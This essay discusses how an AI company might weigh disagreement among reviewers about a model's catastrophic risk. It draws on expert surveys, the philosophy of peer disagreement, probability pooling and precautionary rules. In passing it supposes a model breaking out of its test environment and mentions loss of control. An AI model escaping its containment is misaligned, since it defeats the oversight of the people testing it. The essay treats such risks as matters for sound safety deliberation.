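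Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read in the middle of the survey, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had an effect.

The 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe may not represent AI experts as a whole. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those worried about catastrophe may have been more likely to do so. If they were twice as likely to reply, a true figure of 63% would have produced the same result. The statement is also easy to agree with. Since 43% of the experts thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

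### Larger surveys and forecasting panels

A bigger sample doesn't remove these problems. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who responded in June and July 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). 87% thought the benefits of AI as a whole outweighed or balanced its risks.

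These answers are compatible with a well-known 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Someone who gives that estimate can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed the question. But the question O'Donovan and colleagues asked shows only what people worry about most, not how likely they think anything is, so a company deciding about one catastrophic danger can't get a probability from it.

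The choice of respondents can matter even more than the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question from people attending a talk at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording and the date account for some of the difference, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than average.

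By late 2026, people who work on AI appeared gloomier about it in some surveys. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts surveyed for a 2025 Pew Research Center report. Opinion may have shifted, though part of the gap could come from surveying different groups of people.

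Asking the same people repeatedly avoids that difficulty. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this over three years with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in LEAP's ninth round, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population.

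Even careful panels can go wrong over wording. According to a discussion attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a reader found an error in how it had handled one question, which involved predicting other people's judgments rather than giving one's own probability. The institute has also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out why, which may be more useful to a divided company than another average of forecasts.

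Averaging experts' forecasts can produce a view that hardly any of them holds. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts on who would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few organisations or countries to manage it and 54% expected dozens, with few in between. According to CFR, one group thinks progress will keep requiring vast computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. If either group is right, a forecast halfway between them would be wrong.

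Saeri and colleagues found disagreement about priorities too. Their experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. But when each expert picked three top concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

### From AI in general to one model

None of these surveys covered a specific model that a company was about to release. A company can learn from them that serious concern about AI is common among people who understand it, which is a good reason to have a review process, but not whether the model it has just finished is unusually dangerous.

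A review panel member who considers every advanced model too dangerous will object to the new one whatever the tests show, so the objection adds nothing to what the company knows about that model. But if a reviewer objects to 80% of the models that are too dangerous and 5% of those that aren't, their objection is sixteen times as likely when a model is too dangerous as when it isn't (0.80 / 0.05 = 16). The same reasoning applies to approval, so a company learns very little when a reviewer who has never objected to anything approves the next release.

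An expert who objects to every release may be right, because all advanced models may be too dangerous. But that is an argument about whether to build such models at all, and the company should consider it when making that decision. It shouldn't count the same general belief as new evidence at each release.

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that general disagreement should be taken seriously because experts in a mature technical field don't disagree about whether a machine might kill everyone. In most fields, immaturity is reassuring because people can't build a powerful version of something they don't understand. Physicists still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near making an atomic bomb. But AI developers can produce ever more capable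 systems without understanding how they work.

This is a good argument against a company concluding that a model is safe because experts haven't agreed that it is dangerous. It is less helpful in choosing between models, because the field is just as immature when a company releases a modest update as when it releases something far more capable. People still have to examine the arguments on each side, as the supplement recommends.

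### Whose disagreement counts

Philosophers have detailed theories of when someone is an epistemic peer, but a company needs rougher tests that it can apply before it knows which side each expert will take.

The first thing to consider about a reviewer is how much they know about the danger under dispute. The ten reviewers are judging a route to harm that could be a cyberattack, and someone who is excellent at training models may know little about breaking into computer networks. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate the severity of only the risks they knew about, then let everyone choose their top concerns from the full list. Unsafe or excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth by severity, possibly because people worry about different things when they consider risks outside their own fields.

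A company could abuse this test. Requiring reviewers to know instrumental convergence well would exclude most of the academics Field surveyed, who tended to be less worried, while the company might exclude many safety researchers if it required a strong record in building models. A panel on a danger such as loss of control probably needs both kinds of knowledge, and few people have both.

Reviewers also need access to the evidence. An outsider who has read only a published summary can raise a sound general objection, but can't dispute what a log means if the company hasn't shared it. Outsiders' access may get worse. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep for themselves any models that could speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected public release. Several people with experience inside the companies thought they had learned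 things from seeing progress first-hand that academics were missing.

The people with the best access usually have a financial stake too. An employee who owns shares may lose money if a pause delays a profitable release. The employee's approval still has some value, but a company should be wary of a panel whose members would all profit from the same answer. A warning counts for more when it goes against the interests of the person giving it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) repeated a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, against scaling at full speed for much longer. That warning is more persuasive from him than it would be from a rival.

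Pachocki was also among the 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter to the US government about slowing AI development. Many signatories presumably had shares or salaries at stake. But they asked for an international effort that could slow the whole field, which would hurt their employers much less than stopping alone. An employee who asks their own company to cancel its next release goes further against their own interest.

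Dissenters can have interests too. A safety researcher's funding and reputation may depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Academics may face the opposite pressure. One researcher told Field and colleagues that people at universities feared losing funding if they discussed such scenarios. Participants also pointed out that companies have reasons to exaggerate their models' abilities to investors, which could make the models sound more dangerous as well as more valuable. A company should ask reviewers on both sides to declare such interests and then check their arguments more carefully, but it shouldn't exclude everyone who has an interest, because hardly anyone who understands the model would be left.

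A panel can contain fewer independent opinions than it has members. Participants in a study by Field et al. reported that their colleagues generally thought as they did. People who already believe in rapid AI progress also tend to join AI companies, where they hear more from others who believe in it. If both dissenters among the ten reviewers took their 10% estimate from the same colleague's memo, the company has something closer to one independent objection than two. But the other eight reviewers may have influenced one another just as much. Collecting written probability estimates before the panel meets would preserve whatever independence there is.

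Lastly, dissenters should give reasons that other people can check. An objection is much more useful if it identifies a result that the majority has misread or an assumption that may be false. A reviewer who says only "This model frightens me" may be drawing on experience of watching many models misbehave, and that could deserve a follow-up conversation. Field and colleagues often asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 interviews discussed such evidence or milestones to watch for. It seems reasonable to expect a dissenting reviewer to answer that question, and to ask the majority as well. Dissenters shouldn't have to persuade the majority before their objection counts, because that would rule out any disagreement that persists.

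### Doubt for sale

Tests of this kind matter partly because companies have created disagreement on purpose. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry fought the evidence that smoking causes cancer. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. The industry only had to make the question look unsettled, not show that cigarettes were safe, because governments were reluctant to act while scientists seemed to disagree.

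Oreskes and Conway found that some of the same people contested one danger after another. Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute about 45 million dollars for medical research, and later disputed the evidence on global warming. He wasn't a specialist in either subject. Newspapers that gave such critics equal space left readers with the impression that the field was evenly divided.

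The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner asked in 2015 when dissent of this sort damages research. They were thinking mainly of climate science, where researchers had to answer endless demands and some became afraid to state their findings as strongly as the evidence allowed. They proposed four conditions that are together enough to make dissent harmful to inquiry: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards; the dissenters care more about avoiding risks to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation, than about avoiding risks to the public; and the two sets of risks fall largely on different people.

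Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that relying on such criteria is a mistake because nobody has found a reliable way to identify illegitimate dissent. Scientists often disagree about which standards apply, and a good critic may be challenging the standards themselves. Someone with a bad motive can also make a correct objection. Institutions that try to suppress harmful dissent anyway may silence or deter legitimate critics, and the public may trust the research less.

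Their worry applies especially well to AI. Methods for testing advanced models are new and change quickly, so a rule against breaking established standards would have few standards to draw on. It could also be used to dismiss a reviewer whose only complaint is that the standard tests no longer detect the danger. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions can still prompt a question the panel should ask, which is who would be harmed if a particular objection turned out to be wrong, but they are a poor basis for deciding whom to ignore.

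### When doubt brings protection

The philosophers in this debate mostly discuss cases where doubt delays protection. Tobacco companies gained from such doubt because sales continued while the argument went on. Dissenters on an AI review panel, by contrast, doubt that a model is safe, and if they succeed, the company pauses.

Biddle and Leuschner's conditions therefore don't fit the two dissenters among the ten reviewers, who care more about catastrophe than about lost revenue and so put the public's risks ahead of the producer's. The majority comes closer to meeting the conditions, since it rejects the hypothesis that the model is too dangerous, and rejecting it wrongly could be disastrous. This doesn't make the majority dishonest or its work poor, but it does mean that a company can't dismiss its cautious employees by comparing them to the tobacco industry's scientists.

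An AI company also has a strong incentive to pay for reassurance about its product and very little to pay for alarm, so the kind of campaign that Oreskes and Conway describe is less likely on the dissenters' side.

Still, people have manufactured alarm before. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had been paying him, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, and measles returned. Wakefield presented himself as protecting children while attacking a vaccine that protected them. Pausing an AI model over a false alarm could likewise harm the public as well as the producer, for example if the model would have helped hospitals or defended computer networks.

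The company's rules affect how tempting it is to invent an objection. Under a trigger rule, anyone who can create the appearance of serious disagreement can stop a release, which might be useful to a competitor or to an employee who opposes the project for unrelated reasons. An evidence rule gives them less power because they must also change the estimate of the danger. A company with a trigger rule therefore has more need to check a dissenter's expertise, access and reasons before counting their objection.

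Doubt can also help a company that wants to proceed. If its reviewers find worrying evidence and its executives reply that experts disagree about what it means, the executives are using uncertainty much as the tobacco companies did, though they may be doing so sincerely. The eight reviewers could be right that the risk is only 0.1%, but the company would need to defend that figure with evidence about the model, not by pointing out that the other two reviewers haven't convinced everyone.

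## How far disagreement should change a risk estimate

A company that treats disagreement as evidence about a model has to decide how strong that evidence is. Philosophers have mostly studied a smaller version of this problem, in which two people who respect each other disagree and must each decide what to believe. Conciliationists think that people who find that a peer disagrees should move their credence towards the peer's. Defenders of the steadfast view think that people may sometimes keep their credence despite the disagreement. A conciliationist would probably tell the eight reviewers who put the risk at 0.1% to raise their estimates several times over, while a defender of the steadfast view might let them change nothing.

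### The restaurant bill

Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. One of them does the sum in her head and gets $43 each. Another gets $45. The two have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now consider $45 about as likely as $43.

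To work out who made the mistake, each friend has to set aside the calculation they are arguing about. One can't argue that the answer is $43 and so the other must be wrong, because the other can make the same argument for $45. Before the meal, both would have said they were equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed, and all that has happened since is that they disagreed. For the same reason, the eight reviewers can't dismiss the other two by saying that the risk is only 0.1%. They would need an independent reason, for example that the same two had predicted break-outs by the last five models and none had happened.

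In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga defends the equal weight view, which says to give the judgment of someone you consider equally reliable as much weight as your own. He imagines two friends who consider themselves equally good judges of horse races. They watch many races, often disagree about which horse won, and never learn the official results. Suppose one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about seventy times and would conclude that she was the better judge, without checking any results. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks her 70% confidence was never reasonable.

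Something similar can easily happen inside a company. If the majority overrules the same cautious colleague at every release and counts each occasion as a mistake on his part, he will get a reputation for bad judgement even though nobody has checked whether he was wrong.

Conciliationists don't think every opinion deserves equal weight. If the second friend had announced that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, the first could have ignored her. According to Christensen, this is because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend evidently hasn't made that comparison. Strong confidence alone would not justify ignoring someone. In another of his examples, two friends each add up three numbers on a ticket from a million-ticket lottery to see whether it won. The first gets a losing number and is almost certain that the ticket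 lost, but should become much less sure if the second says it won.

The total on the bill rules out $450, but the eight reviewers have no similar maximum to rule out 10%, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. The 10% estimate may still seem just as silly to them, since it is a hundred times their own. But they are more like the friend with the lottery ticket, because their strong confidence depends on reasoning that another competent person has done differently.

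Christensen imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and are each 65% confident of a different diagnosis. If one doctor knew that her colleague was slightly more reliable, she ought to treat the patient according to the colleague's diagnosis, which means moving her confidence more than halfway toward the colleague's. Christensen concludes that if the two are equally reliable, she should move about halfway.

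### The dissenter has to move too

People usually make this kind of argument to get a majority to listen, but it applies just as much to the dissenters, who have learned that eight people they regard as equals think they are overestimating the danger a hundredfold. Christensen thinks that a diner who disagreed with seventeen expert calculators and stayed just as confident would be grossly irrational, even if he happened to be right. Elga says much the same about someone who disagrees with 99 peers, if those peers reached their answers independently.

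If all ten reviewers adopted the simple average of their estimates, each would put the risk at 2.08%. The eight in the majority would raise their estimates by about two percentage points, and the two dissenters would lower theirs by about eight. A dissenter who tells the majority to move toward her view while she stays at 10% is therefore asking them to do something she isn't willing to do herself.

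Full conciliation would also end the disagreement. All ten reviewers would have the same estimate, and if they agreed on how much risk was acceptable, they would either all want to pause or all want to proceed. In the example, the ten have discussed their estimates and nobody has changed theirs, so either some of them are being stubborn or they don't really regard one another as peers.

This creates a problem for a company that collects estimates after a discussion. Suppose the two dissenters follow the conciliationist rule and lower their estimates to 2.08%, but the other eight reviewers stay at 0.1%. If the company then averages the ten figures, it gets about 0.5%. This counts the majority's opinion twice, because the dissenters had already taken it into account, and it reduces the influence of the only two people who followed the rule. This is another reason to collect written estimates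 before the panel meets, and to record reviewers' estimates after the discussion separately.

### What the evidence supports

Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), defended the steadfast view that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement doesn't by itself make it unreasonable to keep the same belief. Part of his case concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, which has divided philosophers for decades. Kelly imagines another world with exactly the same arguments, where everyone happens to favour taking one box. He argues that a student who has studied all the arguments should be equally confident in either world, because the arguments are the same and it is an accident how many people accept each answer.

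On this view, a company should consider what is in the test logs and ignore how many reviewers are on each side. But people misread logs. Christensen replied that everyone already knows they might be mistaken, but an actual disagreement is evidence that somebody has made a mistake. He compared this to a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She has to ask someone to check the dose, even if she is in the other 1% and got it right.

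Kelly later accepted much of this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time. Each of them says it is unsound. She should become less confident even though she is right, because she can't tell whether she or her colleagues made the error.

However, Kelly did not accept the equal weight view. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.8 in some claim and a peer has a credence of 0.2. If they split the difference, they both end up at 0.5, whether the evidence strongly supported the claim or strongly counted against it. Kelly thinks this can't be right, since they still have the evidence after comparing opinions. He also considers two people with credences of 0.7 and 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.3. If they average, they agree on 0.8, and the equal weight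 view implies that this credence is now reasonable, even though both misjudged the evidence.

His alternative, the total evidence view, is that a person should consider both the original evidence and what other people have concluded from it. A proof is very strong evidence and can outweigh one colleague's objection, but as more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more relative to the original evidence.

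This seems to me the most plausible account of what is reasonable to believe, but a company can't use it as a formula.

An executive who wants to give more weight to whoever read the logs correctly still has to find out who that was, so collecting opinions can't replace looking at the evidence. If the two sides disagree about what a particular log implies, someone should recheck that log before anyone averages their estimates. Kelly's example of two people who agree on 0.8 is also a warning about panels that don't disagree at all, because if ten reviewers misread a test in the same way, their agreement will make a wrong estimate look reliable.

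### When confidence is justified

Lackey, in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008), thinks that both camps are wrong to look for one answer to every disagreement. On her view, how far a disagreement should change a person's belief depends on how much justified confidence they have in it and what they know about their own condition. Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence* describes one of Lackey's examples, in which a person has eaten at a favourite restaurant for 15 years and a friend suddenly says that it is on a different street. The best explanation is that something is wrong with the friend, because the person knows that they themselves aren't exhausted or affected by medication but can't be nearly as sure about the friend.

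Besong objects that Lackey's view can license dogmatism. In his example, Keith sees a man steal a library book and is sure it is Tom, whom he has often seen in his classes. He calls out Tom's name and the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence then says that Tom has an identical twin and had told Terence he would be thousands of miles away that day. Keith had excellent grounds for his belief and knows his own state of mind better than Terence's, so Lackey's view seems to let him stay just as confident. But he should obviously become less confident, because the thief may have been the twin.

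The objection is good and applies to review panels. A majority may have had good reason to be confident until a dissenter pointed out a possibility that nobody had considered. The weight of the dissent then depends on whether the majority can answer it, not on how confident the majority was before.

Reviewers of a new AI model rarely know it as well as someone knows a restaurant they have eaten at for 15 years. They are estimating the chance of something that has never happened, involving a system perhaps a few months old. On Lackey's view, most of them would therefore have to revise their estimates when others disagree. There are exceptions on narrower questions. For example, a reviewer who watched a model get out of its test environment needn't doubt that it did because a colleague who skimmed the summary says otherwise.

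More generally, a company can't rely on Lackey's view or on steadfast views that appeal to self-trust, because these views give each person in a dispute some reason to favour their own side, such as better knowledge of their own condition. The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, thinks it is deeply misleading to treat a conflict of opinion as a matter for neutral arbitration. But a chief executive deciding between ten reviewers is supposed to be something like a neutral arbitrator, and she has no inside knowledge of any reviewer's mind. Even if each reviewer may reasonably stand firm, that gives her no reason to side with the eight.

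### Objections to equal weight

Conciliationism faces a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013) that not everyone believes the equal weight view. A philosopher who accepts it and regards its critics as peers therefore has to become less confident that it is true. Some defenders reply that a basic rule for weighing opinions has to exempt itself, which is coherent but looks somewhat ad hoc.

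This should worry a company less than it worries philosophers, because a company can adopt equal weighting as a policy without being certain it is the correct theory of rational belief, just as a club can decide things by majority vote without thinking majorities are always right. Disagreement also still matters even if conciliationism is in doubt. If a reviewer at 0.1% thinks it equally likely that she should move to 2.08% or stay put, averaging the two figures gives about 1.1%, eleven times her original estimate.

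A more serious objection is that science needs people who keep pursuing ideas their colleagues reject. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s. If he had deferred to his colleagues and studied something else, the evidence might have taken even longer to emerge. Elga mentions a related problem, that people might stop thinking questions through and adopt the average opinion of their peers. If everyone did this, the average would soon be worthless.

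A researcher can work on an idea without thinking that it is probably true. The philosopher Will Fleisher uses this point to defend conciliationism, distinguishing belief from the commitment that researchers make to a theory they are pursuing. A dissenting reviewer could accept that the risk is probably nearer 2% than 10% and still spend the next month trying to make the model do what she fears. The company should want her to, because if she is right, she is the person most likely to look in the right place. But it shouldn't treat her persistence as further evidence that the model is dangerous.

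The theories also describe disagreements between peers, and Croce notes that exact peers are extremely rare. But people can be equally reliable overall without being alike, so this matters less than it might seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors in reliability such as ability, evidence, background knowledge, time and bias, and an advantage in one can make up for a weakness in another.

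If the company thinks some reviewers are better placed than others to judge the risk, it can give their estimates more weight. Suppose the two dissenters spent three months attacking the model, so the company counts each of them double. The average then rises from 2.08% to 3.4%. If the company instead thinks they are alarmists and counts each as half a reviewer, the average falls to 1.2%. The dissenters' weight differs by a factor of four between these two cases, but the average differs by less than a factor of three. Being unsure whether the dissenters are exactly peers is therefore a poor reason to ignore them.

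The equal weight view is harder to apply to deep disagreements. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about related questions, such as whether people have souls and what rights there are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly everything relevant, so she doesn't regard her as a peer. Elga argues that if Ann tries to set all of those questions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth's reliability. Something similar may be true of the experts Field surveyed, who tended either to see AI as a controllable tool or to expect it to become an uncontrollable agent. If the ten reviewers are divided in the same way, they may be unable to use the equal weight view to decide how far to change their estimates. The executive still needs an estimate, though, and unlike Ann, she may not belong to either camp.

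### Turning ten estimates into one

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated formula. "Give everyone equal weight" doesn't specify a formula, and Elga says his view does not in general require people to average their probabilities. Three common formulas give very different results for the ten reviewers.

| Formula | Two dissenters at 10% | One dissenter at 10% |
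|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.08% | 1.09% |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 0.26% | about 0.16% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(8 × 0.1% + 2 × 10%) / 10 = 2.08%

A company that averages ten reviewers' risk estimates is in effect treating each reviewer as having a one-in-ten chance of being the person who understands the model correctly. If two reviewers put the risk at 10% and eight put it at 0.1%, the company is assuming a 20% chance that the risk is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. Averaging makes good sense when reviewers have seen the same evidence and disagree about which account of it is right.

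The geometric mean of odds works with ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a risk of 10% has odds of 0.1/0.9, or one to nine. The company multiplies the ten reviewers' odds together, takes the tenth root and turns the result back into a probability:

(0.001/0.999)^0.8 × (0.1/0.9)^0.2 ≈ 0.00257, or a risk of about 0.26%

When estimates are compared by ratio, the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts about as much as the difference between 1% and 10%, since both are roughly tenfold. This approach suits a panel whose members are all making noisy guesses at the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some multiple.

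To find the median, the company puts the estimates in order and takes the middle one, or the point halfway between the middle two. Using the median means assuming that the middle of the panel is about right and that extreme estimates are probably mistakes. It protects well against a reviewer who has misplaced a decimal point. But the two dissenters have no effect on the median, and would have none even if they said 90%. With ten reviewers, the median stays at 0.1% until there are five dissenters, when it jumps to about 5%.

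The choice of formula can therefore determine whether the company releases the model. If the company won't accept a risk above 1%, it would pause under the arithmetic mean even with only one dissenter, but release the model under the other two formulas. If its limit is 0.2%, it would pause under the geometric mean with two dissenters, but not with one. The company should choose the formula before seeing the estimates, because an executive who chooses it afterward can select whichever one gives the decision they want.

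Reviewers can manipulate the formulas too. If the two dissenters exaggerate and say 50%, the arithmetic mean rises to about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only to 0.4%. But a reviewer who wants the release can push the geometric mean down. If one of the eight says the risk is one in a billion, the geometric mean falls from 0.26% to about 0.06%, and the arithmetic mean hardly changes. A single reviewer who says the risk is zero brings the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other nine say.

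The formulas also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a further test produces a result that everyone agrees is ten times as likely if the model would cause a catastrophe as if it wouldn't. With the geometric mean of odds, the company gets 2.5% whether it pools the estimates before or after the reviewers take the result into account. With the arithmetic mean, it gets 17.5% if it pools first and 11.3% if the reviewers update first. The gap arises because the result was less surprising to the dissenters, so they should now have more than their original 20% of the weight. If the company increases their weight accordingly, it gets 17.5% both ways. Some people nonetheless regard the gap as a flaw in arithmetic averaging.

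Evidence about which formula works best comes mostly from forecasts that can be checked against what happened. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that a method based on averaging the logarithms of odds did better than simple averages on geopolitical questions. It also pushed the pooled forecast further towards 0 or 1, which helps when forecasters each know different things. The ten reviewers have all seen the same test results, and there is no long list of past catastrophes to score their forecasts against, so it is hard to know whether the finding applies to them.

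For a panel like this one, the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend, because the reviewers probably disagree about which account of the model is right, and the 10% figure might be correct. But if one reviewer in ten says 10%, the mean is at least 1% however sure the others are, so a company that uses this mean with a 1% limit gives every reviewer something close to a veto.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

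There is a way to adjust a low estimate that doesn't require counting heads. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), considered what happens when scientists argue that the chance of some disaster is extremely small, as they had about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The argument gives a probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to include the possibility that it isn't:

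P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a company has an argument that its model has only a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if so. The possibility of a flaw alone adds 5% × 1%, or 0.05%, to the risk. The total is about 0.051%, roughly fifty times what the argument suggested. Lowering the argument's figure to one in a billion would barely change that total. The company could do much more good by having someone look for the flaw.

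Good scientists do sometimes base their predictions on false assumptions. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about six million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, an error that checking their arithmetic more carefully would not have revealed. The lithium contributed a great deal, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

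Taking the arithmetic mean amounts to using the share of reviewers who dissent as the chance that the other eight reviewers' reasoning is flawed. If the company puts that chance at 20%, and thinks the dissenters' 10% is right in that case, the formula again gives a total of 2.08%. But the share who dissent is only a crude guide to the chance of a flaw. The company might examine the majority's reasoning, find it fairly convincing and put the chance at 5%, for a total of about 0.6%. Or the dissenters might identify an assumption that nobody can defend, in which case even 20% would be too low.

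Correcting for possible flaws in the reasoning behind an estimate changes low estimates much more than high ones. If there were a 20% chance that the dissenters' reasoning was flawed, and the majority was right if so, the dissenters' estimate would fall only from 10% to about 8%. This is a good reason to distrust very small estimates more than moderately large ones, but it doesn't show that the larger estimate is correct.

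The weak point is that somebody has to guess how high the risk would be if the safety argument were flawed. A bad argument for safety doesn't make a model dangerous, and a high enough guess could make any technology look unacceptable. The eight reviewers may also have already allowed for their own mistakes, perhaps by saying 0.1% when they thought the risk was one in a million. The company should ask them whether they did this before making the same allowance again.

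### When dissent supports the majority

Dissent can make a model look more dangerous, but it can also make the majority more credible. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argued in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that disagreement among experts can give outsiders a reason to trust what the experts agree on. When experts agree about everything, they may be following a leader or keeping their doubts to themselves. Open disagreement suggests that they are thinking for themselves, which makes the agreement they do reach stronger evidence.

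A made-up example shows how large this effect could be on a review panel. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its ten reviewers judge independently and a 50% chance that they would all approve anything the chief executive wanted. An independent reviewer approves 90% of acceptably safe models and 50% of models that are too dangerous. For each result, the table gives its probability if the model is acceptably safe divided by its probability if the model is too dangerous.

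| Reviewers who approve | Times as likely if the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 8 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 |

Unanimous approval is almost no evidence of safety here, because reviewers who approve everything would also produce it. A single dissenter shows that the reviewers are free to object, which makes the other nine approvals strong evidence that the model is safe. A second dissenter weakens the case for safety, and a third makes the overall result evidence against it.

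These figures depend heavily on how much the company suspects its reviewers of conforming. If the company were certain that they judged independently, unanimous approval would be by far the best result, about 357 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. So Dellsén's argument doesn't justify welcoming a dissent as proof of a healthy culture and then ignoring what the dissenter said. Appointing someone to object wouldn't help either, because an assigned objection doesn't show whether the other reviewers felt free to object.

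### From a probability to a decision

The company shouldn't keep using the majority's 0.1% unless it finds a mistake in the two dissenters' reasoning or an independent reason to trust them less. The disagreement is evidence that someone has misjudged the model, possibly the eight experts in the majority. But the company shouldn't adopt the dissenters' 10% either. Anything from about 0.3% to 2% seems defensible, and claiming more precision would be misleading.

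The pooled figure also leaves out the spread of opinion. Ten reviewers who all said 2.08% would have the same arithmetic mean as the divided panel, but further investigation might not change much. With the divided panel, finding out who is right could move the estimate down to 0.1% or up to 10%, and either result could change the decision. Disagreement therefore makes the case for investigating stronger than the average alone would suggest.

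Whether to pause in the meantime depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a 2.08% risk means 20,800 expected deaths, a 0.26% risk means 2,600, and the majority's 0.1% means 1,000. Someone who considers 1,000 too many would pause even if no expert dissented. But a person who expects the model to save 50,000 lives, and would lose that chance by pausing, might release it even at a 2.08% risk.

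## When precautionary rules let disagreement justify a pause

A company that puts the risk from its model at 2.08% has to decide whether that is high enough to stop. Governments face the same kind of decision when scientists disagree about whether a chemical or food is dangerous, and many apply some version of the precautionary principle. This is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before a danger is scientifically certain. Past mistakes are one reason these rules exist. Regulators paid too little attention to early warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent a great deal of harm.

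Under some precautionary rules, two dissenters out of ten would be enough to justify a pause. Under others, the chief executive could still go ahead, but she couldn't justify that by citing scientific uncertainty.

### Harm, evidence and action

Any precautionary rule has to specify which harms count, how much evidence of them is enough to act on, and what action to take. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) adds that the rule should specify whether the action is compulsory or merely allowed. Disagreement among reviewers bears only on the evidence, since it doesn't change the severity of a catastrophe or the drawbacks of a pause.

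Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under the declaration, if environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Sandin and colleagues call this version argumentative because it limits the arguments people may use without telling them what to do, and they think it demands very little.

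Under a rule like Rio's, a chief executive could not reject a pause merely because eight of her ten reviewers were unconvinced of the danger. She could still reject it because it would cost too much, or because she had good evidence that the risk was only 0.1%. Expert disagreement alone therefore doesn't require a pause under this version. The rule is useful mainly against executives who, as the tobacco companies did, treat an unsettled question as permission to carry on.

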